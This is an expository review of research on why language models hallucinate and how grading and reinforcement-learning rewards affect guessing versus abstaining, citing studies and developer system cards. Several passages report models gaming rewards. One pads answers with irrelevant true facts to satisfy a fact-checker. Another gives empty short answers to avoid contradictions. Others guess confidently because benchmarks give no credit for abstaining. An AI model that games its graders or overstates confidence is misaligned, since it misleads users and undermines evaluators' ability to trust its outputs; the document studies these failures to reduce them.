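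With lookups disabled, the model of Feldman and colleagues lacked the facts it needed but still wrote biographies, and about 81% of the claims in them were unsupported. Removing facts from a network therefore does not by itself stop it from making claims about them.

The same problem affects tests of forgetting, an ability both teams present as an advantage of their design. Feldman and colleagues trained their model on questions about 200 invented authors, then deleted the database entries for 5% of the material. On the deleted facts, its behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of a model that had never seen them. But a model that has never seen a fact may invent one, so a model can pass this test without abstaining.

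A lookup can also return the wrong fact. Feldman and colleagues found that most errors on questions about rarely viewed subjects came from incorrect retrievals, fewer from missing ones, and very few from misuse of a correct result. If the similarity threshold is too low, the program may return the birthday of someone with a similar name, and if it is too high, the program will miss facts that are in the database.

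An explicit lookup could still help developers who want to add abstentions to a corpus but cannot predict which facts the model will fail to learn. They could delete some database entries on purpose, so that those lookups fail during pretraining, and put "I don't know" in the text that follows. The model might then learn to abstain whenever a lookup fails, including for people it has never encountered. This would build abstention into pretraining without human feedback, but neither team tried it.

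The theorem would still apply to the model and database together. If the database comes from the training corpus, it adds no facts, and the system can avoid guessing about facts missing from the corpus only by being miscalibrated. If the database also draws on another source, such as a register of births, the missing mass falls because the system has more information, just as it would with more training data.

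### A database, a calculator and "I don't know"

The question-answering machine that Kalai and colleagues describe takes this approach to its limit. It answers questions in its database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, does calculations such as 3 + 8, and declines everything else. If the database is correct, the machine never hallucinates, even though it has had no RLHF and needs no training in text prediction.

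In the earlier example, the corpus answers 80% of questions and the source abstains 10% of the time. If such a machine's database holds every answer in the corpus, the machine answers 80% of questions correctly and declines the other 20%. The source gives the same responses 74% of the time (72% correct answers and 2% abstentions), so the machine's miscalibration is 0.26. This is more than the singleton rate of 0.18, so an error rate of zero is consistent with the theorem. If the database covered only 5% of questions, the machine would still make no errors, but it would decline 95% of questions and its miscalibration would be 0.86.

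The machine disproves the claims that every possible system must hallucinate and that only RLHF can prevent it. But the machine still needs to abstain. If it had to name a date for every birthday question, it would be wrong about almost everyone missing from its database. Whatever its architecture, a system that cannot get an arbitrary fact from its parameters, a database or any other source can avoid the risk of a false answer only by declining to answer.

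Kalai and colleagues say that such a machine would be easy to create, which is true for a fixed list of questions. But if it recognised only the exact wording in its database, it would decline the question about gold if someone phrased it differently. To handle new wordings, it would need a way to judge whether two questions mean the same thing, and errors in that judgement could again produce false answers, as they do in limited-memory models. The machine also could not write a biography or summarise a report unless somebody had already stored the finished text.

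## The case that post-training is not enough

A general-purpose assistant has to answer far more questions than the machine with a database and a calculator, and there are two arguments that the usual measures will not make such an assistant reliable. The first, from computability theory, is that every model must get some questions wrong, however its developers train it. The second is that developers could train models to abstain, but have little reason to do so while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

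### The diagonal argument

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a computer program that takes any string of text and returns another. It assumes that a function *f* gives the one correct output for every input. In the paper's sense, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from *f*'s on at least one input.

This definition covers much more than plausible falsehoods. It includes gibberish and correct answers worded differently from *f*'s. Taken literally, it also includes "I don't know", unless *f* gives that reply. A model counts as hallucinating if it fails on even one of infinitely many inputs.

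The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Imagine a numbered list of all models of some kind, such as all those whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Each stage of training has its own place on the list, so a model that has seen ten examples and the same model after eleven are separate entries. Now number all possible questions too, and suppose for simplicity that every answer is a number. Let the correct answer to question *i* be one more than the largest answer that models 0 to *i* give to it. With invented answers, the start of the list might look like this:

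| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Model 2 | 5 | 8 | 9 |
| Correct answer | 5 | 8 | 10 |

Model 2 answers questions 0 and 1 correctly but gets question 2 and every later one wrong. Model *k* is wrong from question *k* onwards, so every model on the list makes infinitely many errors. More training only moves a model further down the list. A program could compute the correct answers by running the models and adding one, but it would have to be slower than any model on the list.

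For computable models in general, Xu and colleagues apply the argument to one model at a time, because no program can list every program that always returns an answer. Each model then has its own function that it cannot learn. They infer that neither step-by-step reasoning nor checking its own answers can eliminate a model's hallucinations. They consider this result more general than Kalai and Vempala's bound because it covers all computable models, but it does not give a hallucination rate.

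### What the argument leaves open

The correct answers in this proof depend on what the models answer, whereas a person's birthday stays the same whatever a model guesses. The theorem therefore shows that no model is right in every conceivable world, which is much weaker than showing that every model must make errors about this one. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates, but add that any model that answers some unseen questions will hallucinate "in some formal world". A calculator also answers sums it has never seen, and we have no reason to distrust it just because the proof covers a world in which 3 + 8 is not 11.

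Kalai and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues' paper among several claims that hallucination is inevitable, and reply with their machine that declines whatever it cannot look up or calculate. The machine never states a falsehood, so it answers Xu and colleagues if that is what hallucinating means. It does not answer them if hallucinating means failing to give the correct output, because the machine usually doesn't give it.

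The argument matters more in practice for problems that are too hard to compute. Xu and colleagues give the example of listing every string of *n* characters over a two-letter alphabet. For *n* = 40 there are about 1.1 trillion strings, too many for any existing model to write out. Some of their other examples, such as deciding whether any of a given set of integers add up to a target, are hard only if P ≠ NP, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. A model given such a problem can still truthfully reply that it cannot solve it.

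Xu and colleagues also exempt models that get information about *f* from a source other than training examples, such as a knowledge base or a search engine. This makes sense because *f* is computable, so an outside source could in principle contain a program for it. They say such sources may be effective but leave open how well this approach would scale. Their theorem is therefore not an argument against retrieval, and it limits post-training only if "enough" means being right about everything.

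### Infinitely many errors can be rare

A model can be wrong on infinitely many questions and still almost never make an error in practice. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves this in a setting close to that of Xu and colleagues. In slides for a talk on the paper, Suzuki illustrates the idea with numbers whose probabilities halve at each step. If the numbered questions above followed this pattern, people would ask question 0 half of the time, question 1 a quarter of the time, question 2 an eighth, and so on. A model that was wrong on every question from number 20 onwards would then be wrong on infinitely many questions, but a user would meet an error only about once in a million questions.

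Suzuki and colleagues allow each input to have several acceptable outputs. For example, if mathematicians have shown that a question is undecidable, an acceptable answer is that the standard axioms neither prove nor disprove it. They first strengthen the negative result by constructing a single set of correct answers on which every computable model fails infinitely often. They then prove that, whatever the correct answers are, a suitable training method can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero. The method needs enough error-free examples, and users' questions must come from the same distribution as those examples.

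The training method in the proof, a "rote memoriser", stores every question and answer in the training data. If a new question is in that data, it returns the stored answer, and otherwise it returns an empty string. Its error rate is therefore at most the missing mass, which shrinks towards zero as the data grow if the distribution stays fixed.

The amount of data is enormous. Suppose nearly all questions have at most *n* characters, drawn from an alphabet of *S* symbols, and the tolerated hallucination rate is ε. Then a number of examples of the order of *S*ⁿ/ε, multiplied by a logarithm, is sufficient. With 26 letters, a space and questions of up to 20 characters, *S*ⁿ alone is about 4 × 10²⁸. Suzuki reports that this exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case, and takes this as a sign that the worst case is too pessimistic for natural language, where answers follow patterns. If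 nobody knows how long questions tend to be, enough data will still work eventually, but nobody can calculate the amount in advance.

The theorem looks more demanding than it needs to be because the definition counts an empty reply as a hallucination unless it is an acceptable answer. If an empty reply counted as an abstention, the memoriser would never hallucinate, even with a tiny corpus, and would need the additional data only to raise its coverage.

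Suzuki and colleagues conclude that when hallucination is a practical problem, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the diagonal argument. This is convincing, but it does not show that existing data and algorithms are good enough, and it does not affect the singleton bound. The paper sets aside Kalai and Vempala's result on the grounds that it concerns a real-world distribution that differs from the training distribution. This is misleading, because Kalai and Vempala draw the training documents from the same distribution that the model is trained to match.

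*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) objects that results of this kind assume the training data adequately represent the environment in which people use the model. Suzuki and colleagues do leave out changes in the correct answers over time. A memoriser that has stored a mayor's name will keep giving it after the mayor loses an election. Abstention helps little if the model has no sign that its answer is out of date, whereas a search might find the new name. A changing world is therefore a good reason to doubt that training alone is enough, but it does not imply any particular error rate.

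### Karpowicz's trade-off

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, makes a different impossibility claim. It concerns questions for which a model has to combine several pieces of knowledge, and four properties of an ideal response:

- The response is truthful.
- It conserves information, so it does not create any that the model's knowledge lacks.
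- It reveals the relevant knowledge that the model has.
- It is the best response that this knowledge allows.

Karpowicz claims that no language model can achieve all four at once. The paper models the inside of a language model as an auction, in which components such as attention heads each hold some knowledge and compete to influence the response. It gives three proofs with different assumptions. One assumes that the components' knowledge is independent and private, and applies the Green–Laffont theorem from mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested participants to report honestly. Another allows the components' beliefs to overlap, but assumes that the components output probabilities and that training uses a proper scoring rule, under which an honest probability earns the best expected score. The last analyses the formula transformers use to turn scores into probabilities,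 and finds a measurable gap between the combined result and the separate contributions. Karpowicz interprets this gap as confidence that exceeds the evidence.

Even if all three proofs are correct, they do not show that a model has to state falsehoods, since it could give up one of the other properties instead. In Karpowicz's own example, a model knows that two countries were holding talks and that one of them wanted a trade agreement, but not how the talks ended. It could invent a deal that cut tariffs by 15%, or it could say what it knows and admit that it does not know the outcome. Karpowicz accepts that the second response is truthful and uses the available knowledge, and objects only that it may seem irritating and unsatisfying, which is a drawback but not a hallucination.

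The gap in the transformer proof does not show that the resulting statement is false either, because it depends on the model's internal scores and would be the same size if the statement were true. Karpowicz acknowledges that the explanation depends on whether the assumptions apply.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The incentive argument makes no claim that reliable models are impossible. Kalai and colleagues argue that post-training can reduce hallucination, but that developers judge the results with tests that penalise abstention. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, including "I don't know". The proof that a model should never abstain takes two lines:

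1. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, and an abstention earns 0.
2. One of finitely many possible answers is right, so at least one guess has *p* > 0 and beats abstaining.

The advantage of guessing can be tiny. If a model knows none of 1,000 strangers' birthdays, it can expect to gain fewer than three points by guessing them all. About 997 of its answers will be false, but it loses no points for them.

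The proof applies only if the grader never accepts an abstention as correct. Kalai and colleagues mention one exception, the Bias Benchmark for QA, which tests for social prejudice. Many of its questions ask who committed a crime when the text gives no evidence, so the correct option is that nobody can tell.

### The survey of ten benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards in June 2025 to find out how common this kind of grading is. They took five from the main leaderboard of HELM, a Stanford evaluation project, and six from the Open LLM Leaderboard for open models; three were on both. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, have their own leaderboards.

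| How the benchmark grades a response | Benchmarks | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice or exact-match accuracy | MMLU-Pro, GPQA, BBH, MuSR | None |
| Equivalence to a reference answer | Omni-MATH, MATH (level 5) | None |
| A mixture of these two methods | Humanity's Last Exam | None |
| Program that checks whether the response follows instructions | IFEval | None |
| Tests that a software patch must pass | SWE-bench | None |
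| Score from 1 to 10 by a language model | WildBench | Partial |

Nine of the ten benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses real conversations and may still favour guessing. Its instructions give a score of 3 or 4 to responses that do not help the user in a meaningful way, which could well include an abstention, while a fair response with factual errors or hallucinations can get 5 or 6.

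Humanity's Last Exam also reports confidence calibration, but Kalai and colleagues point out that this does not measure hallucination. A model that answered every question wrongly and reported 0% confidence each time would be perfectly calibrated. Language models used as graders also sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct.

The survey covers a few prominent benchmarks at one point in time, and the Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025. The survey shows that the best-known benchmarks had much the same rule, but it does not measure how much of the hallucination in current models results from that rule.

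### From benchmarks to models

A benchmark's grading can affect a model even if the developer never trains on that benchmark. A team that compares two versions of a model and releases the more accurate one will tend to pick the version that guesses more. Kalai and colleagues argue that scores influence choices of data, architecture and algorithm in this way throughout development. They also note that hallucination benchmarks have struggled to gain wide use, so they expect little from adding another.

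*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. If a reward model gives more weight to length and confidence than to accuracy, training will push the language model towards detailed fabrications. The reward model's scores directly affect how the language model is trained, whereas a benchmark may only affect which model a developer chooses.

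But developers can resist this pressure. OpenAI released a GPT-5 model that was slightly less accurate than its predecessor in the earlier SimpleQA results because it abstained far more often. Incentives may therefore slow progress, but they don't guarantee that developers will always choose the model that guesses.

### Penalties and confidence thresholds

A test can reward abstention by subtracting points for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −*L*. A guess with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

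*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

This is above zero when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). If the test-setter wants models to answer only when they are more than *t* confident, the penalty should make *L*/(1 + *L*) equal to *t*, so

*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

The table applies the rule to a model that is 60% sure of its answer.

| Threshold *t* | Penalty *L* | Expected score of answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
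| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

At a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3. The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives it as 2, which corresponds to a threshold of two-thirds. The *Nature* version gives the correct value.

The same incentive can also be a reward for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention *t* and a wrong answer 0, a model again does best to answer only when *p* is above *t*. Kalai and colleagues use this form in most of their experiments because they find it simpler to understand. Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in India's entrance exams for engineering and medicine and in earlier versions of the American SAT.

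Some developers also penalize wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues cite the "net score" in Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which subtracts one point for every wrong answer and so corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%. They consider this score arguably better than ordinary accuracy but not right for every purpose, since an invented acronym does much less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift.

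### Open-rubric evaluation

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question itself, which they call an open rubric. A question might say that an error loses three points and an abstention loses none. The same question could appear again with no penalty and an instruction to make a best guess, and a good model would then answer more often. If the penalty is unstated, a cautious model outscores a bold one only when the penalty turns out to be high, so no model is best in general unless it is always right.

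They also want existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench, to adopt open rubrics. A separate hallucination test would leave the incentive to guess in place on every other benchmark.

To see whether this would change what developers adopt, they tested four models on 4,326 SimpleQA questions, with and without the check described earlier, in which a model abstains if its two answers disagree. Each cell below gives the score without the check, then the score with it.

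| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

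The check makes every model look worse under ordinary accuracy and better under a stated rule. But a penalty of 1 favours the check even when the rule is unstated, so the penalty alone corrects much of the incentive. In the column with a stated rule and no penalty, abstaining would be pointless, so Kalai and colleagues had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. The improvement of one or two points there therefore comes from a second attempt at the question, not from better abstention.

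### Objections to the incentive account

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask an assistant a question. A model could learn to abstain when unsure on tests that announce a penalty for wrong answers, and still guess in ordinary conversation. Karpowicz suggests that people prefer complete narratives to partial ones. If so, a reward model trained on their judgements could encourage guessing even if every benchmark penalised wrong answers.

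In *Incentives or Ontology?*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) reject the incentive account altogether. They argue that a transformer has no internal sign of its own ignorance, so no reward could teach it when to abstain. It must always produce a next token, and a low probability shows only that a continuation has little precedent in the training text. On their view, "I don't know" is another pattern the model reproduces when the context resembles its training examples.

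A model that must produce a token can still abstain, since "I don't know" is itself a series of tokens. The point about precedent is also weaker than it looks for arbitrary facts. If the training data contain no precedent for a stranger's birthday, the model has no information about it. The point is stronger for popular misconceptions, which have plenty of precedent but are false.

SimpleQA results in the *Nature* article give more direct evidence against the objection. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to make its best guess, it answered 98.5% of the questions, and about 22% of its answers were right. Without that instruction, it answered 36.8%, and about 43% were right. If the model had declined questions at random, the share of right answers would have stayed at about 22%. It must therefore have had some indication of which questions it was likely to get wrong, although more than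 half of the answers it gave were still false.

Ackermann and Emanuilov propose an external "Licensing Oracle" instead, which checks each claim against a structured store of facts and makes the model abstain if the claim fails. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests. Such a system can confirm only what its store covers. The result shows that an external check can work where the store is good, but it does not show that training a model to abstain must fail.

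## How much feedback training reduces hallucination

If hallucination survives post-training partly because grading rewards guessing, a better reward should reduce it. In several experiments since 2025, changing the reward did reduce hallucination, in one case cutting a model's wrong answers to short factual questions from about 61% to 28%. Other rewards made little difference or made things worse. Most of the improvement seems to have come from models making fewer claims rather than from knowing more.

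### From a reward to a change in behaviour

A typical step of reinforcement learning works like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A program, a second model or a person gives each answer a score, called the reward.
3. The training procedure compares each score with the average for that question.
4. It adjusts the model to make above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely.

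Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before feedback training. When reward and penalty are best balanced, the probability of each response is its original probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a model can only answer or say "I don't know", β is 0.25, and the model initially declines 10% of questions of every kind. The table shows how often it would decline after training with three different rewards. The numbers are invented.

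| Reward | Stranger's birthday (1 in 365 guesses right) | Answer right 30% of the time | Answer always right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a correct answer, 0 for anything else | 9.9% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 for a correct answer or "I don't know", 0 for an error | 86% | 65% | 10% |
| 0.8 for any confident answer, 0.4 for "I don't know" | 2.2% | 2.2% | 2.2% |

Rewarding only correct answers hardly changes how this model responds to questions about strangers' birthdays, because a guess is almost never rewarded. But it teaches the model to stop declining questions it can sometimes answer. A real model cannot separate the two kinds of question as clearly, so it may also start to guess more birthdays.

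The last row represents raters who prefer a confident date to an admission of ignorance, so a wrong date gets the same reward as the right one.

An automated judge of overall quality can have the same weakness. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which correcting a response's factual error raised a language model's score for it by only 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10. When Qwen3-8B, an open reasoning model, was trained with such scores as the reward, the share of false claims in its long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%, though its error rate on short questions fell slightly, from 60.6% to 58.4%. The judge was a model, so this is only indirect evidence about human raters.

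Preference training can also work without a separate reward model. In direct preference optimization (DPO), developers collect pairs of answers and train the model to make the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The model may learn to give more accurate answers or more appealing ones, depending on which kind was labeled "better".

### Early results

OpenAI reported an early success in 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that it had fine-tuned on example answers and then trained with RLHF. On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The theorem does not cover such tasks.

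In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI said that the model scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on internal factuality tests. The two models also differed in pretraining, so the gain cannot all be attributed to RLHF. The report shows the effect of RLHF more clearly on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The GPT-4 base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and the large improvement came after RLHF. Feedback can correct a misconception without supplying a missing fact, because the pretraining data usually contains the truth as well as the error.

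Tian and colleagues (2023) applied DPO to pairs of answers ranked by automatic fact-checking. They reported error rates lower than Llama-2-Chat's by 58% for biographies and 40% for medical questions. Llama-2-Chat is a model of the same size that Meta had already trained with RLHF. These are relative reductions, and the researchers used automatic checking both to rank the training answers and to measure the errors.

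Fine-tuning a model on facts it lacks can make it hallucinate more. Gekhman and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a Google model on questions and answers, some of which contained facts new to it. The model learned the new facts slowly, and as it learned them it made more errors on questions about other facts. Kalai and colleagues describe the pattern as an initial fall in hallucination followed by a rise. One possible explanation is that training a model to give answers it has no basis for teaches it to do so generally. Later researchers have therefore tended to train models on their own answers, ranked by accuracy.

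### When only correct answers earn a reward

Developers train reasoning models largely on mathematics and code, where a program can check the final answer. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) measured how this training affects how often models decline to answer. They trained four small open models on about 40,000 competition problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. They then gave the models questions with no answer, such as a word problem that lacks a necessary number, and told them to reply "I don't know" if they did not know.

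All four models declined to answer less often after training. On one set of unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards. The other three ended at 1% or lower. On a set of unanswerable questions outside mathematics (such as where all aliens are located), the four models declined between 1% and 16% of the time after training.

These models seldom declined to answer even before training, so the tax reduced a rate that was already low. It was also largely avoidable. When Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the models for declining those, three of the four models declined at least 70% of the unanswerable questions in each test, with some loss of mathematical accuracy. The fourth, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, hardly changed on the mathematical tests.

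Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, explain in theoretical terms why rewarding final answers causes problems. If a model always gives the same wrong answer to a question, every attempt scores zero, so there is no difference in reward to learn from. This explains why training might leave a confident error in place, but not how training would create one.

Li and Ng also argue that the learning signal has "extremely high" variance when correct answers are rare. But their formula makes the variance proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of a correct answer, so the variance shrinks as *p* approaches zero. The signal is noisy only relative to its average. When *p* is 1%, the variance is 99 times the square of the average, which could make training slow and unstable but would not necessarily lead to more falsehoods.

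### Do reasoning models hallucinate more?

OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models it released in April 2025, reported more hallucination than in the older o1. On PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, o1 answered 47% correctly and hallucinated on 16%, while o3 answered 59% correctly and hallucinated on 33%. The smaller o4-mini answered 36% correctly and hallucinated on 48%. OpenAI said that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more correct and more false ones.

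The figures partly fit this explanation. If the remaining responses were abstentions, o1 declined 37% of the questions and o3 only 8%. But the error rate among answered questions also rose, from about 25% to 36%, perhaps because the additional questions o3 attempted were harder. PersonQA is an internal test, so outsiders cannot check the figures. The models also differ in more than the amount of reinforcement learning.

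Researchers comparing open models have reached conflicting conclusions. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, tested models on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, an easier set of factual questions. They found that the effect depended on how developers had trained the model:

- Models that had learned from worked examples and then from reinforcement learning gained accuracy. DeepSeek-R1 answered 28.5% of SimpleQA correctly, against 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3.
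- Models that had skipped the worked examples mostly lost accuracy. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero fell from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA.
- Models that had only imitated a stronger reasoning model lost accuracy on average, by between 0.4 and 9.6 percentage points.

Yao and colleagues treat lower accuracy as more hallucination, but accuracy does not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. Accuracy can also fall because a model breaks down. They found that models without the full training sequence tended to get stuck in loops or give a final answer that contradicted their own reasoning. For Qwen3-32B, they compared the same model with its reasoning mode on and off, not before and after training.

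DeepSeek-R1 did worse than V3 in long answers. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used VeriScore, a program that splits an answer into claims and checks each one against web search results. On average over six sets of questions, evidence supported 44.7% of R1's claims and 55.0% of V3's. R1 also made fewer supported claims per answer (27.0 against 30.7). QwQ-32B, another reasoning model, also had a lower share of supported claims than its non-reasoning counterpart (38.3% against 51.4%), but it made more supported claims.

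These results for R1 are compatible with its higher accuracy on SimpleQA, because guessing more often can raise both accuracy and errors. Long answers also give a model many more chances to add an unsupported detail.

Li and Ng found higher hallucination rates in six reasoning models than in their non-reasoning counterparts. However, four of the six were only trained to imitate R1, so their results show the effect of training on R1's reasoning rather than of reinforcement learning itself. Of the three benchmarks, one was TruthfulQA, which tests misconceptions, and another had the model judge which of two given answers was right. Li and Ng also read through 200 questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not, and attributed most of R1's errors to false steps in its reasoning.

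A later survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reports growing evidence that reasoning models hallucinate more, but describes the question as open for models with the full training sequence. That seems right, because the studies give good reason to think that training on mathematics and code does not by itself make a model truthful, but they don't show that reasoning has to make it less truthful.

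### Rewarding checked facts

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, most of them at Meta, also tested whether a different reward would help. They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which does not normally reason before it answers. They fine-tuned it on its own most accurate responses, each with a passage of reasoning, then used reinforcement learning on about 4,000 further questions. The basic reward was the share of an answer's claims that VeriScore could support. They could add a bonus for the number of supported claims, and another if a language model preferred the answer to one from the original model.

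VeriScore took about two minutes to check an answer, which is too slow for reinforcement learning. The researchers cut the time to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel.

The table gives averages over the six sets of questions. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's, so 50% means no difference.

| Training | Unsupported share of claims | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
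|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 23.5 | 50% |
| Fine-tuning on its own best answers | 44.1% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 32.2% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Fine-tuning, then reward for accuracy only | 30.3% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Fine-tuning, then reward for accuracy and number of claims | 25.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Fine-tuning, then reward for accuracy and preference | 31.9% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The model with the lowest error rate also gave the least helpful answers, because it had learned to fill them with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked about Leon Wildes replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed facts about immigration law. Adding the preference bonus to the reward for accuracy largely solved this problem and lowered accuracy by less than two points.

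The trained model's answers may still contain some padding. On the hardest set of questions, the trained 8-billion-parameter model made 20.2 supported claims per answer, and evidence supported 54.8% of its claims. DeepSeek-V3, with more than 80 times as many parameters, made 10.9 supported claims per answer, and evidence supported 22.3% of its claims. The smaller model is unlikely to contain more knowledge about these subjects, so its higher scores probably came from making easier claims. GPT-4o's judgments slightly favored the original model's answers on this set.

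The researchers used different models to check answers during training and in the final evaluation, which reduces the risk that the trained model only learned to satisfy one checker. But both checks followed the VeriScore method, and the study had no human validation.

Chen, Asai and colleagues used a simpler reward. They collected web pages for each question in advance, and a larger model checked the whole answer against the relevant passages. The answer earned 1 if nothing in it contradicted the passages and 0 otherwise, so an answer with one error earned the same as an answer with ten. "I don't know" earned 1, because it contradicts nothing.

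They compared this reward with several alternatives on Qwen3-8B. The long answers in the table were biographies and descriptions of other subjects. The short ones answered questions from PopQA, which covers facts such as people's occupations, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. In AlpacaEval, a language model judges the general quality of answers.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | False share of claims, long answers | Error rate, short answers | AlpacaEval score |
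|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Fine-tuning on its most accurate answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| DPO on pairs ranked by accuracy | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Reward for overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Reward for the share of supported claims | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Reward for answers without contradictions | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The all-or-nothing reward reduced errors the most and did little harm to general quality. Scores in mathematics and coding did not fall. In biographies, the average number of claims dropped from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims stayed almost the same, going from 8.8 to 8.6. The training thus removed about 16 of 21 false claims per biography. By the study's main measure, however, 45.8% of the model's claims in biographies were still false.

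This result depended on the penalty for moving away from the original model. When the penalty was too weak, the model learned to avoid contradictions by giving very short, uninformative answers. The reward gives no credit for detail, so only the penalty keeps the answers detailed.

Both teams found that a reward for accuracy led to worse answers, but they remedied this differently. Other methods also reward the detail that such answers lack. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards an answer for accuracy and for covering a checklist of facts that the original model can already state correctly. This avoids searching the web during training, and it should avoid pushing the model to state facts it never learned. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) similarly gives each training question a list of information that a good answer should contain.

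### What developers report about newer models

System cards, which developers publish with a new model to report its test results, cover much stronger models than these experiments do. But they usually compare released models that differ in many ways. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for instance, mentions alignment improvements to the pretraining data and to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. If these changes together lowered a hallucination rate, nobody outside the company could tell how much of the drop was due to feedback.

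The figures are also hard to compare over time. According to Aigazine, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 gives these results on prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations:

| Model (all in "Thinking" mode) | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

An AI model with web access did the grading, and no independent group appears to have repeated the test. By this measure, GPT-5.2 made about a third fewer major errors than GPT-5.1 but only about a fifth fewer than GPT-5, because GPT-5.1 had made more than GPT-5. thezvi's *GPT 5.5* reports that OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on real conversations that users had flagged. Those conversations are likely to be harder than typical ones, so an error rate measured on them would not be comparable with the earlier rates.

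A new model also does not always hallucinate less than the one before it. Anthropic reports finding "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, confidently stated an answer that it was unsure of. Anthropic is criticizing its own product here, so there is little reason to suspect flattery. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* also describes Opus 5 as more prone to hallucination than Claude Fable 5, another recent Anthropic model.

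*Honesty & Hallucinations* summarises Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, which count errors and abstentions separately. On a deliberately hard set of questions in 12 languages, based on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language, the model answered 12.1% wrongly and said it was unsure on 55.2%. It answered the remaining 33% or so correctly, which means roughly 27% of the answers it gave were wrong. In a test whose questions contained false premises, it was honest about them 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.6.

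Researchers outside Google, most of them at a competitor, have tested one of its models. The SimpleQA scores that Kalai and colleagues published in *Nature* imply that Gemini 3 Pro answered 28% of the questions wrongly and declined 1%, while Claude Opus 4.5 answered 30% wrongly and declined 33%. Neither result shows what feedback training contributed.

### Which errors the training removes

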